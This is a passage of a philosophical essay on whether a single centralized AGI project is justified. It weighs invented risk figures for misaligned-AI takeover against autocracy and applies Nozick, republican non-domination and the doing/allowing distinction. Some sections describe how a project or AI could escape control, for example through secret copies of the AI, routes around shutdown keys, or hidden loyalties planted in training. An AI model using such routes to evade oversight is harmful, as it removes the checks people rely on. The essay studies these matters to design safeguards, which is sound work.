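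Nozick also asks who gets the profit from crossing a boundary. Full compensation leaves the victim exactly as well off as before, so the person who crossed the boundary keeps all of it. If the two had bargained beforehand, they would probably have split it.

He doesn't conclude that we should forbid every risky act. Many risks are too small to frighten anyone, and a driver can't negotiate with everyone he passes. But the argument from fear applies well to an AGI project. Even if the founders could fully compensate every victim of persecution, billions of other people might spend years afraid of permanent subjection. The founders can fairly answer that people are already afraid of misaligned AI, and that a project that made them visibly safer might reduce fear overall.

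Nozick mentions a further difficulty but sets it aside. If your position was already getting worse, it is unclear whether compensation should restore you to where you were or to where you were heading. This makes a large difference for an AGI project. The single project leaves each member of the persecuted tenth 0.01 units worse off than she would be in a world of several projects, but 0.16 units worse off than in a world where nobody builds AGI and neither disaster can happen.

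### What the project would owe the people it forbids to compete

A centralized project also has to stop others from training the most capable AI systems. Nozick thinks that if we forbid someone an ordinary and important activity because he might harm others, we must compensate him for the disadvantage. For example, if we forbid a man with epilepsy to drive, we owe him roughly his taxi fares minus what he saves by not running a car, because we have made ourselves safer at his expense. But Nozick thinks we owe nothing to a man we stop from playing Russian roulette on a stranger.

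A rival AI company whose next model had a serious chance of killing everyone would resemble the roulette player, and its shareholders could hardly demand compensation for lost profits. But the project's founders intend to build the same kind of model themselves, and they forbid rivals mainly because competing developers would rush one another. The owner of a careful rival company could therefore complain that she bears a loss for everyone else's safety. On Nozick's principle, the founders would owe her compensation for the disadvantage the ban causes her, but not for the profits she might have made. They might compensate her by letting her company use the project's models on fair terms.

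Foreign countries would have a stronger claim against a worldwide project, because it would deny them a means of defending themselves as well as a commercial opportunity. They resemble Nozick's independents, whom a protection agency stops from enforcing their own rights. He argues that an agency that keeps a monopoly on force must protect everyone in its territory, even if some people have to pay to protect others. By the same reasoning, a project that forbids a country to have its own advanced AI must protect that country, including from the project itself.

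In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren (2026) argues that Nozick's justification of the state fails at every step. If so, compensating the people excluded by a monopoly on AGI wouldn't be enough to justify the monopoly, though compensation might still be necessary.

### What we owe the people who are actually harmed

Nozick mostly asks when we may act, while Endörfer asks what we owe the person whom a beneficial activity eventually injures. In his example, ten million people live under flight paths. One of them is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, and who loses an arm when a piece of an airplane falls on him. Suppose that $500,000 would compensate him. The airlines could pay that sum to anyone injured this way. Or, since each person's risk is one in a million, they could pay everyone under the flight paths fifty cents in advance and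 give Jeb nothing more.

Both schemes are worth fifty cents to each person beforehand, so an ex ante contractualist has no reason to insist on paying Jeb after the accident. If the airlines offered each person a dollar in advance, she would have to prefer that. Endörfer calls this callous, and that seems right.

He considers several ways to defend the ex ante view. One is that everyone has a general duty to help a man who has lost an arm. If this duty is generous enough to make up for Jeb's injury, ex post contractualists can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage. If the duty covers only the trip to the hospital, the ex ante view is still callous. Another defense is that people are naturally cautious and would insist on proper insurance. But a somewhat larger payment in advance would persuade most of them to go without it, and Jeb would again lack adequate compensation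 for his injury.

Ex post contractualists, who look at what Jeb actually suffers, avoid the problem. They can permit the flights as long as the airlines compensate victims almost in full.

We can construct a similar case from the worked example. Suppose the founders promise to pay each member of the persecuted tenth only if an autocracy arises, and set the payment to cancel her expected loss of 0.01 units from the project. Since an autocracy has a 9% chance of arising, they need to promise only about 0.11 units. A woman who lost everything under the autocrat would get back about a ninth of it. The promise would have cancelled her expected loss, but few people would say she had no complaint left.

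Endörfer accepts that money can't make up for some harms, such as death. He thinks we should give up a practice whose benefits are much smaller than a life, but only if it is almost certain to kill someone. He lets contractualists discount less likely harms. Awkwardly, this means that an AGI project with a 9% chance of ruining 800 million people might not need a compensation fund, even though an airline that will injure about ten farmers does.

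### Paying the persecuted tenth

To be as well off as she would be with several projects, each member of the tenth would have to receive the equivalent of 0.01 units, or 8 million units in all. The other nine tenths gain 72 million, so they could compensate the tenth and still come out ahead. Economists have long noticed that a change can pass this test even if the winners never pay anyone, which leaves the losers worse off.

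Hansson's demand for a fair share might also require a larger payment. If everyone should gain equally from the project, the founders have to split the total gain of 64 million units among 8 billion people, giving each person 0.008 units. Under a stricter standard, everyone would face the same expected loss.

| Aim of the payment | Paid to each of the persecuted tenth | Paid by each of the nine tenths | Total |
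|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody loses from the project | 0.01 | 0.0011 | 8 million |
| Everyone gains equally from the project | 0.018 | 0.002 | 14.4 million |
| Everyone has the same expected loss | 0.0405 | 0.0045 | 32.4 million |

On paper, the nine tenths who gain could easily meet even the strictest standard of fairness, since each would still be 0.0055 units better off than with several projects.

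In practice, they have gained safety, and since nobody can hand over part of an improved chance of survival, they would have to pay in something else. If we value a life at $10 million, as the planners of the chemical plant did, 0.01 units is worth $100,000. The smallest of the three totals is then $80 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year. Each person in the nine tenths would owe about $11,000, which is more than many of them earn in a year. Putting a lower value on lives in poor countries would reduce the bill, but it would also make it cheaper to endanger poor people than anyone else.

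The founders would also have to identify the people they owed. To pay only the tenth who would be persecuted, they would need a list of everyone a future autocrat would want to persecute, and the autocrat could use that list to find his targets. Paying everyone the same amount would make the list unnecessary but cost ten times as much.

The project would also have to pay compensation before anything went wrong, because nobody could collect it after an AI takeover that killed everyone, or from an autocrat who controlled the courts. Even if people were paid in time, a ruler could later seize their bank accounts, houses and land. The most secure compensation is therefore something that can't be taken back, such as a heart operation or an education.

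### Shares, guarantees and liability pools

The project could compensate people in advance by giving everyone a share in its future profits, but the shares would pay out only if neither disaster happened. That outcome has an 84% chance in the worked example, so a share worth about 0.012 units in that outcome would offset the expected loss of someone in the persecuted tenth. But she would get the money only if nobody had persecuted her. If the autocracy came, her share would be worth whatever the autocrat decided.

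A security guarantee would work better than compensation because it would reduce the danger. For example, several governments might hold keys to the project's computers, so that its leaders couldn't run their most capable systems without outside approval. Suppose this cut the rise in autocracy risk from 4 points to 3. Each member of the tenth would then be exactly as well off as with several projects, without any compensation. Each person in the other nine tenths would gain another 0.005 units. The guarantee would lower total expected harm by 44 million units, while a transfer of 8 million units would make nobody safer. Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer cites, argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if others could get similar benefits while imposing less of it. The founders should therefore look for guarantees before they offer compensation.

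A guarantee is only as good as the guarantor's power to enforce it after the project succeeds. A promise from the project would offer almost no protection against its own leaders, and a promise from a government without comparable AI might not offer much more. Someone outside the project would need to hold the keys to its AI systems before those systems were built.

Developers could also pay into a fund for victims, as American nuclear companies do under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act lets members of the public claim for injuries and damaged property after a nuclear accident, and it encouraged companies to build power plants by capping what each could owe. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025), the owners of each site buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors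 in the scheme contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in all. A surcharge could bring the total to just over $16 billion.

The scheme has worked for a fairly small disaster. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the litigation ended in 2003. The American Nuclear Society, which supports the Act, says payments go out faster because a single federal court can hear the claims.

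The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that after a large disaster, Congress would have to approve any payment above the limit, and that the Act doesn't say where the money would come from. According to EBSCO's summary, critics call the Act a subsidy for nuclear power and complain that it protects operators even when they have been negligent. In Hermansson and Hansson's terms, the owners decide and benefit, while the public bears the risk above the limit.

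For an AGI project, $16 billion would come to $20 for each member of the persecuted tenth. A larger fund would help only up to a point. When one reactor fails, the owners of the others can pay, but a single AGI project would have no fellow developers to share the cost. The people around Three Mile Island also had independent courts throughout the 24 years of litigation. A fund like this could sensibly cover survivable harms, such as an AI system that shuts down a power grid or an official who uses the project's models to spy on opponents, but it couldn't cover the two disasters that matter most.

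### Whether a risk of autocracy has a price

Even if somebody solved all these problems and gave every member of the persecuted tenth $100,000 that no ruler could take back, the payment would still rest on a guess about how much they mind the risk. Nozick's definition of full compensation depends on the recipient's own preferences, and one person might be delighted with the money while another might not accept ten times as much. People who wouldn't die for any sum still take slightly dangerous jobs for slightly higher wages, so a risk to someone's freedom may have a price even if she would never sell her freedom outright. But the only reliable way to find out whether a payment is enough for someone is to offer it and let her refuse, and the founders can't give each of 800 million people that choice.

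Some ways of treating people are also wrong even if the victims are compensated. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets anyone load five bullets into a six-chambered gun, fire it once at a stranger's legs and then pay for the injury. Even if the money fully made up for the injury, the stranger could reject the rule because of how it lets others treat him. Endörfer gives conduct that threatens people's autonomy as one example of what they can reject for this kind of reason. He quotes Peter Railton's warning that compensation can become "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others". This warning would apply to a founder who sent out 800 million checks and continued the project without consulting the recipients.

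The objection is especially serious if unchecked power is wrong in itself, whatever the ruler does with it. But even if only harm matters, political freedom is an unusual thing to sell. Jeb can take the airline's money and still sue if another piece of metal falls on his farm. Someone who accepts payment for the risk of autocracy could lose the courts and elections that would enforce the agreement.

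## The view that unchecked power is itself the wrong

In the worked example, the single project has a 9% chance of ending in autocracy. On the views discussed so far, the wrong lies in that chance or in how the founders impose it, and most of these views leave nothing to object to if the project keeps its power and treats everyone well. Republicans (named for the Roman republic, not the American party) would still object. They think a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her whenever he likes, even if he never does. On this view, a project that could overpower everyone would wrong everyone from the day it gained that ability.

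### The kind master

Philip Pettit, the philosopher who did most to revive this idea, develops it from two older theories of freedom in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024). On his account, Thomas Hobbes thought you are unfree only if something stops you from doing what you want. A prisoner could then free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Isaiah Berlin raised that objection and required every option to be an open door, including the ones you don't care to use. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. Even if he leaves them all open and nobody interferes with you, you still need his permission to walk through.

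Republicans call the doorkeeper's power domination, from *dominus*, the Latin word for a slave's master. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* supposes that the slave gets better at reading his master's moods, and so suffers less and less interference. If freedom were only the absence of interference, flattery would be making him freer, but he is still a slave even though his life has improved.

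Not all power over other people is domination. A master dominates because he can interfere at will and with impunity. Some republican theorists think that effective rules known to everyone are enough to prevent domination. Others, including Pettit, think the people subject to a power must control it.

### The chance of abuse and the ability to abuse

In the worked example, the single project avoids both disasters 84% of the time. Suppose that in all those cases it ends up stronger than everyone else combined, and nobody can control it. Everyone then has a kind master. A consequentialist counts their loss as zero, but a republican thinks the project dominates them with probability 1. The 9% is only the probability that the project mistreats them.

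Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, take the opposite view, that power acquired through AI causes harm only if someone uses it to disempower other people. By that standard, the kind master's subjects have suffered no harm so far.

Even a small disagreement about this can change the verdict on the project. The single project lowers the average person's expected loss by 0.008 units compared with the race. Suppose that having a kind master is a loss of 0.01 units for each person, or 1% of everything that makes life worth living, and that the race would never leave people with one. An 84% chance of that loss adds 0.0084 units to each person's expected loss under the single project, which makes it worse than the race.

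Some of the harm would be practical. People who depend on someone's goodwill have to work to keep it. A government might drop an investigation of the project, or a newspaper might drop a critical story, for fear of annoying the project's leaders, even if the leaders had threatened no one.

### How a project could gain this power

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first successful AGI project might turn into a world government without anyone planning it. If developers can make AI do what they intend, they have to decide whose intentions it should follow. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board final authority, including the right to change the AI's written constitution. An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI systems rapidly design more capable ones. The project might then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other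 countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing similar systems.

The project could give the power back, for instance by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders. But "that would be the project's choice", as Forethought puts it, so its leaders would be in the position of Pettit's doorkeeper. The danger also depends on the project's success in controlling its AI, since its board could not rule with an AI that the project had never learned to control.

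Forethought describes the note as work in progress and the scenario as speculative. Progress might stall, or competitors might soon catch up. The project's power would depend on how fast the explosion was, how long it lasted, and how far the project could manage without outside suppliers. The probability of 1 therefore applies only once a project has gained this power without effective checks. Before that, people face a risk of domination, which may be much larger than 9%.

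Owen Cotton-Barratt applies the republican idea to a single project in an essay comparing it to Tolkien's One Ring. He says that everyone else would live by the project's permission, and that this may be bad even if the project acted benevolently. He also thinks the way it gained power would be partly illegitimate. A company that sells useful products, or a movement that persuades people, gains influence with other people's cooperation, but a project that suddenly outgrew every other institution would undermine them, even if many were later glad of the result.

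He separately worries about corruption. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can object, and the project's leaders would no longer depend on anyone. The project might also attract people who want power, and its well-meaning members might justify terrible acts as "safer". These are reasons to expect abuse, so a consequentialist can also accept them and raise her estimate of 9%. The complaint about living at the project's mercy would remain even if somebody proved its leaders incorruptible.

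The essay is deliberately one-sided. Cotton-Barratt grants that a single project might be inevitable or even the best available option, and he would have more trust in a decision to build one if the people making it admitted that it was partly an evil.

### Domination before the project succeeds

The founders might dominate people long before they had such powerful AI, by deciding what risks everyone else must run. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) discusses residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in 2018 slashed the tires of experimental self-driving cars and threw rocks at them. One man's ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, and the man's wife complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in the test. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the company wronged the residents even though none of them was hurt, because their safety depended on a more powerful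 party whose decisions they couldn't control.

Douglas and colleagues combine this account with the roles people have in a risk. A robotaxi developer dominates pedestrians, who can't keep the cars off their streets except by campaigning for a ban. It doesn't dominate its passengers, even though they depend on it, because they chose to ride and it has to answer to them. Everyone outside an AGI project is in the pedestrians' position.

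Douglas and colleagues think that a developer's obligations can stop dependence from turning into domination. In their example, surgeons and patients depend on the developer of an AI system that designs surgical tools, but the developer has a duty to reduce the risks and must account for how well the tools work. This is convincing for surgical tools because hospitals can investigate failures and regulators can forbid the system. But if the developer of an AGI project could ignore its regulator, people would still depend on the developer's goodwill to fulfill its duties.

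This also explains why the payments discussed in the last section wouldn't satisfy a republican. Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that people may still be dominated after they are compensated. They suggest giving those at risk a part in the decision and a way to contest it.

### Whether several companies would dominate people too

Supporters of a single project can reply that a handful of AI companies might have just as much power over the public. Having several companies is better than having one project only if each will stop the others from mistreating people. Rival companies have good reason to stop each other from seizing a country, but much less reason to stop each other from spying on customers or manipulating voters. One company might also win the race outright, which would leave the public under a single developer's power anyway.

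Forethought thinks a private winner would be especially dangerous. Its AI might answer to the chief executive alone. Even if it answered to the board, the chief executive might outwit the directors or start ignoring them. But a company is the least likely kind of project to win, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A government-led project has no higher domestic authority over it. Republicans therefore can't simply prefer the race, and have to ask who could stop the leading developer under either arrangement.

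### Whether preventing an AI takeover would reduce domination

A misaligned AI that took control would also dominate people. Douglas and colleagues assume that AI systems aren't moral agents, so we couldn't blame one for dominating people, but Pettit's definition requires only an agent that can interfere at will. Someone who wants to minimize domination might therefore support the project because it makes an AI takeover less likely.

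That depends on how often somebody would hold unchecked power without either disaster happening. If the project always held unchecked power in those cases and competing developers never did, the chance of domination would be 100% with one project and 15% with several. If nobody ever held it, the chances would be 16% and 15%. Suppose that competition left somebody with unchecked power in a fifth of the cases without a disaster. The chance of domination would then be 15% + (0.2 × 85%) = 32%, and it would be lower with a single project only if that project's power went unchecked in less than about 19% of such cases. On these figures, a supporter has to show that the project would be slightly better checked than competing developers would be.

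Someone who cared only about domination would hardly mind if the AI killed everyone, because nobody would be left for it to dominate. Any sensible republican must also care about people's lives, and then has to say how much domination matters by comparison. A liberal critic, in the exchange that includes *Response to Eric MacGilvray's Review of The Well-Ordered Republic*, says that Pettit gives non-domination strict priority over other political values, and that Frank Lovett, another leading republican, cautiously retreats from this.

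The philosopher Rainer Forst suggests treating non-domination as a constraint on what we may do instead of a goal to promote. You may not enslave one person to prevent two others from being enslaved, and on this view the founders may not make themselves everyone's masters to prevent an AI from doing the same. The constraint is plausible while the danger from AI is 10% and other remedies exist. It would be much harder to defend if takeover were nearly certain and a single project were the only way to prevent it.

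### Whether the ability to interfere is too common

The strangers behind you on a railway platform could push you under a train, but you don't normally think of them as your masters. *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* argues that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the mere possibility of interference took away freedom, muggers and rogue police officers would make us all unfree, even under the rule of law.

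Republicans can answer that the stranger would go to prison, since Pettit counts an ability to interfere as domination only to the extent that someone can use it with little difficulty or danger. Maheshwari and Nyholm concede that driving, or throwing a frisbee in a park, may involve a little domination, but think the benefits can outweigh it. This helps with everyday risks, but it also lets the founders argue that safety from misaligned AI outweighs the domination they bring.

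Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, raises a more serious version of the objection. If the people are strong enough to resist their government, they are also strong enough to crush any individual, so somebody always dominates her. Lovett and Pettit defend the theory against this charge in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. Pettit later answered that the people could gather the general support they needed only when their complaint was against the government. That seems too hopeful, since majorities have often united against a hated minority. But a crowd must agree before it can act, and the difficulty of organizing one gives individuals some protection. A centralized AGI project would remove that protection, because its leaders could simply give orders to their AI systems.

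The critics are right that probability matters, since the stranger on the platform fears prison only because the police will probably come. But the reason a probability is low matters too. Suppose two projects each have a 1% chance of abusing their power, one because its leaders are exceptionally virtuous and the other because three governments can shut it down. A republican objects only to the first. Even someone who cares only about the 1% should prefer the second, because outsiders can test whether a shutdown mechanism works, but nobody can test how leaders will behave once no one can punish them.

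### Why we accept powerful states

Modern states could crush almost any of their citizens, yet most people accept them. Pettit thinks a state doesn't dominate people just by existing, because no one created or maintains the worldwide system that makes states inescapable. In his view, a state dominates people if its officials can use its power as they please. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, he says a state can be legitimate without each citizen's consent, but only if its citizens share equally in controlling what it does.

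This helps supporters of the project, because it avoids the universal veto that made the consent view unworkable. Pettit's test is whether people who lose a decision can attribute the loss to tough luck rather than to a will that is hostile or indifferent to them. Members of the persecuted tenth could accept a decision to pursue a risky project as tough luck if they had as much control over the project as anyone else and could be sure of keeping that control.

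But Pettit's excuse for the state's existence doesn't apply to the project, since particular people would choose to found it. States also need their subjects' work and loyalty, and Stead and Hobbs explain that AI could remove that need. A constitution that restrains a government while it depends on people might not restrain it once AI can replace them.

Foreigners would have no say in a national project. Forethought would reduce this problem by having a coalition of democracies run the project, with fixed, weighted votes. The coalition would exclude authoritarian countries, partly because 64% of people in a survey of 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Forethought also argues that extending representation from hundreds of millions of people to eight billion would be a modest gain.

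These arguments about the risk of abuse are sensible, but they don't address the complaint of someone the coalition leaves out. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) is willing to assume that dominating a group matters because of what it does to the individuals in it. Billions of people outside the coalition would be subject to a power they couldn't influence. Forethought wants to give excluded countries "credible reassurances" about their sovereignty, but a republican would ask what those countries could do if the coalition broke its word.

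### Checks that could survive

On the republican view, a project is permissible only if other people can refuse its orders, remove its leaders or disable its AI against those leaders' will. Most of the familiar checks on power assume that an official who loses a court case or an election will have to accept the result. The table lists what several checks rely on and what could defeat each one.

| Check | What it relies on | What could defeat it |
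|---|---|---|
| Staff, soldiers or officials refuse an order | The project needs their work | AI systems that can do their jobs |
| A court or an election removes the leaders | Someone stronger than the project will enforce the result | A project stronger than the police and the army |
| A government takes over a private project | The government has more force than the company | A very rapid intelligence explosion |
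| Other countries threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment | The project fears them or needs their supplies | AI-built weapons and factories |
| Outsiders hold keys to the project's computers | The AI can't run anywhere else | A secret copy of the AI, or a way around the keys |

The checks that rely on the project's need for human workers would probably weaken first, because AGI is meant to replace human work. Courts and elections could last longer if the armed forces didn't depend on the project's AI. Threats of war from other countries might last longer still, but they are a very bad way to supervise a laboratory. Forethought points out that a coalition containing the whole chip supply chain would be harder for outsiders to restrain, so it would need strong checks among its own members.

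Keys are the most promising of these, provided their holders are independent and someone regularly inspects the computers. Outsiders could also run their own copies of the AI, so the project would no longer have the only one. But if someone had hidden a loyalty in the original, every copy could share it, so the outsiders would also need to examine the training.

Some other safeguards, such as an internal ethics board or a promise to share the profits or hand over power later, depend on goodwill from the start. Forethought recommends an interim arrangement that the members must renegotiate after a fixed number of years, as the members of the satellite organization Intelsat did. This is reasonable because nobody yet knows how to govern a world with AGI, but a project that had become all-powerful in the meantime could refuse to renegotiate. The deadline would constrain the project if its computers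 stopped working unless the members renewed the agreement.

Developers might also train the AI to refuse illegal orders. If the board can retrain it, this protects people only as long as the board wishes. If nobody can retrain it, republicans who ask only for effective, public rules might be satisfied, but Pettit probably would not be, since people don't control the rules that govern them if they can't change those rules.

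Any check that works today might fail against a more capable system, so the founders would have to set up checks before they needed them and retest them at every step. For example, the key-holders could order an unannounced shutdown and see whether the project obeyed. If they couldn't be confident of disabling the next model, the project would have to stop before training it, even if its safety team thought it would be perfectly safe.

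The key-holders would gain power too, and could use it to blackmail the project or everyone who relied on its AI. But because they could only stop the AI, they would have much less power than the people who could tell it what to do. The founders could reduce the danger further by letting any one key-holder halt the training of new models, but requiring several to agree before shutting down systems that hospitals and power grids already use.

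## Does the project impose a risk or reduce one?

Founders who accepted all these checks could still object to being described as imposing a risk. In their view, AI companies were already endangering everyone, and a single project would rescue people from that danger. Critics reply that the founders would create a new danger, which is rule by whoever controls the project. The description matters because a rescuer needs much less justification than someone who endangers people.

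### Doing, allowing and redirecting harm

Most people think it is worse to push a man into a river where he drowns than to see him drowning and walk on. The first is doing harm, and the second is allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* notes that almost everyone who rejects consequentialism agrees that doing harm is worse. It adds that if there is no moral difference, nobody should object to bombing innocent civilians when this minimizes the number of deaths in a war.

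The distinction counts against a government that wants to found a single project. In the worked example, the government allows a 15% chance of disaster if it leaves the companies alone. If it founds the project, the chance is 16%, and the government will have largely created that risk itself, because its own staff will build the AI that might take over and it will have put the possible autocrat in a position to seize power. Someone who diverts a trolley causes one death to prevent five, but the government would be creating a slightly larger risk than the one it prevents.

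*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Woollard, 2024) discusses several competing accounts of where doing ends and allowing begins. On Philippa Foot's account, the distinction depends on whether the agent started or sustained the sequence of events that led to the harm. On Jeff McMahan's, when someone removes a barrier to harm, it matters, roughly, who put the barrier there. A doctor who switches off a ventilator she has been running may only be letting her patient die, whereas an intruder who switches it off kills him. Competition between developers is a barrier to autocracy. The founders would remove this barrier but didn't put it there, so they look more like the intruder.

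Those running the project might answer that they are redirecting a threat that already exists. Many people who think it worse to do harm than to allow it still think you may divert a runaway trolley towards fewer people. Kamm (2024) asks whether someone may likewise redirect a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city towards a small country town. On this analogy, the project would redirect the danger of AI towards a less terrible outcome.

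But the missile that hits the town is the same one that would have hit the city, whereas an autocrat is a second threat, created by what the founders built to deal with rogue AI. Foot described a closer case. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. She thought the hospital must not make the gas, although the numbers are the same as in the trolley case and nobody intends the sixth patient's death.

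The gas differs from the project in two ways that help the founders' case. The gas is certain to kill the sixth patient, while the project makes autocracy only 4 percentage points more likely. The sixth patient also gets nothing from the gas, while even people whom an autocrat would persecute get a 3-point reduction in the chance of an AI takeover. But the founders would still be creating a threat, so they need an argument that doing so is permissible.

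### The lesser-evil justification

Most philosophers who believe in rights think you may sometimes infringe one to prevent a much greater harm. They call this a lesser-evil justification, and it has two conditions. The harm you prevent has to be large enough relative to the harm you do and the strength of the right you infringe. The infringement also has to be necessary, meaning that you couldn't have prevented the harm in a less harmful way.

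Whether the project meets the first condition depends on how we count. If we subtract each person's losses from her gains first, the nine tenths who aren't persecuted gain nine times as much in total as the persecuted tenth lose. If we count the two dangers separately, the project prevents 240 million units of expected harm from an AI takeover and adds 176 million from autocracy, a ratio of less than 1.4 to one, compared with five to one in the trolley case.

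Subtracting first seems right for a patient who has accepted a drug's side effects in return for a cure. It is more questionable for someone who never accepted the exchange and might value her freedom more than the founders assume, so they can't simply choose the ratio that makes the project look better.

History also gives a reason to insist on a wide margin. *All Watched Over* argues that some past losses of liberty weren't worth it, even though the threats governments used to justify them were real. There were many Soviet spies in America in the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden revealed its surveillance. These examples suggest that frightened governments take away too much freedom for the sake of safety, though they don't prove that the project would be a bad trade, because neither threat could have killed everyone.

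If the project met both conditions, Frowe's argument in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* implies that its founders would generally be required to go ahead. She regards such cases as rescues, and thinks we must ordinarily rescue people unless doing so would require too great a sacrifice from us or violate someone else's rights. Most of her opponents think you may divert the trolley but don't have to. If Frowe is right, a government that wrongly believed the project was necessary would also believe that it was obliged to proceed, which would make the mistake more dangerous.

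### Compared with what?

The worked example has so far compared one project with several. The table adds a third option, a pause in developing more capable AI. Its figures, like the others, are invented.

| | Several projects | One project | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| Autocracy | 5% | 9% | 3% |
| Total expected harm, in units | 1,020 million | 956 million | 212 million |

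A pause still carries some risk of autocracy, because an autocrat could use existing AI or the powers that a government needs to enforce the pause. The figures for a pause also have to include the risk from whatever follows it. If the same race resumed a year later, the risks would be nearly the same as without the pause.

The project lowers one risk and raises the other compared with a race, but it raises both by 6 percentage points compared with a pause. For each person in the nine tenths, this is equivalent to a 9-point increase in the chance of losing everything, and for each person in the persecuted tenth, a 12-point increase. Because the project leaves everyone worse off in both respects than a pause would, it can't be defended as the lesser evil.

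A pause would also delay the benefits of AI, which the example leaves out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Such losses are real, but they have a rough upper limit, since about 60 million people die each year. Even if the project would have prevented all of those deaths from its first day, a pause would have to last more than 12 years before the deaths outweighed the 744 million units it saves.

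Whether the project imposes or reduces risk depends on whether we compare it with a race or a pause. Suppose three men are shooting at bottles on your garden wall while you are in the garden, and the best shot offers to do all the shooting himself. If the other two would otherwise carry on, his offer makes you safer. But you were entitled to a garden that nobody shoots into, and by that standard he is still endangering you. If a policeman who could send all three men home instead appoints the best shot, he can't claim to have protected you, because he could have stopped the shooting.

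If the baseline is what would otherwise happen, the policeman has an excuse he doesn't deserve, because he could truthfully say that he would otherwise have done nothing. The same baseline lets people who create a danger together each excuse themselves. Each of five AI companies could say that the other four would carry on without it, and each might be right, even though the five together produce the whole danger.

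If the baseline is what people are entitled to, nobody can excuse imposing a risk by saying they would otherwise have done something worse. People are surely entitled not to have strangers build something that might kill them. But if nobody can stop the race, this baseline rules out every option, just as a rule of unanimous consent does. It is more useful for working out what the founders would owe people afterwards. Someone who is safer under the project than in a race may still be entitled to compensation, and to have the project end as soon as a pause becomes possible.

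The best baseline for deciding whether a particular government or company may act is what it could bring about, including outcomes it could try for without being sure of success. Under this baseline, the policeman is responsible for what he could do, and a passer-by isn't to blame for lacking a policeman's powers. A pause also counts even if it is unlikely. Suppose a government can either found the project or try to negotiate a pause, and a failed attempt would leave the world with the race. If q is the chance of success, the expected harm of trying is 1,020 − 808q million units, which is lower than the project's 956 million whenever q is more than about 8%.

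The race also differs from a flood because it consists entirely of what people decide to do. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio says that if humanity could coordinate perfectly, it wouldn't strictly need to solve the problem of controlling superhuman AI, since everyone could refrain from experiments that might create an uncontrolled one. He says humanity is racing because it is billions of minds with their own interests. But some of the people who would cite the race as their reason for a single project are themselves taking part in the race.

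### Whether those who started the race can use it as an excuse

The paper *Trolley Problem and Aggression* examines Guido Pincione's comparison of a government to a bystander at the trolley switch, who faces a problem he didn't create. Pincione proposes that the bystander may act partly because turning the trolley is beforehand in the interest of each person it might threaten. This is close to Steigleder's condition that each person affected must be better protected, and the project has the same trouble meeting it. The comparison also doesn't fit a company that has been racing for years, because the company helped create the problem.

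A company that helped to start the race is more like the trolley's driver than a bystander. If the driver does nothing, he will have killed five people, while a bystander who does nothing will only have let them die. The driver therefore has, if anything, a stronger reason to turn. So having helped to start the race doesn't by itself make it wrong for a company to support a single project. But a driver should try his brakes before he steers at anyone, and a company can always stop its own AGI development, even if it can't stop its rivals'.

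If a man carelessly starts a fire that is heading for a village, and he can stop it only by burning down his neighbor's barn, he should burn the barn. But he owes the neighbor far more than a stranger would for burning it to stop the same fire. If he instead lit the fire because he wanted the barn gone, nobody should accept the excuse that he burned the barn to save the village.

He also can't escape responsibility by going home and saying that he merely allowed the village to burn. Philosophers call this allowing oneself to have done harm. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) reports Hanna's argument that it is hard to place this between doing and merely allowing harm, because reasons for thinking it worse than merely allowing harm tend to imply that it is equivalent to doing harm. A company that left the race while its rivals went on using its discoveries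 would be in a similar position. It would have stopped adding to the danger it started, but it would still have some duty to reduce it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic was founded on the theory that it could make AI less risky than it would be without the company, because competitors would copy its safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. He thinks this works better if Anthropic is in the lead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also induces others to race to superintelligence, and that it could set an example from second place.

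If Amodei is right about the overall effect, Anthropic isn't much like the careless man. But nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer. Anthropic also chose some of the pressure it faces. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, the largest stock market debut ever. Investors who pay that much expect growth. If they make it harder for the company to slow down, the company can't use that difficulty as an excuse.

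A coalition of countries that had no leading AI company and had never encouraged the race would have a much better excuse. It would still have to meet the conditions of proportion and necessity, and its project would only add another competitor unless it could get the existing developers to stop. A newly elected American government would be in between. Its members might be blameless, but governments inherit their predecessors' debts, and this one might also inherit a duty to the people earlier governments had failed to protect.

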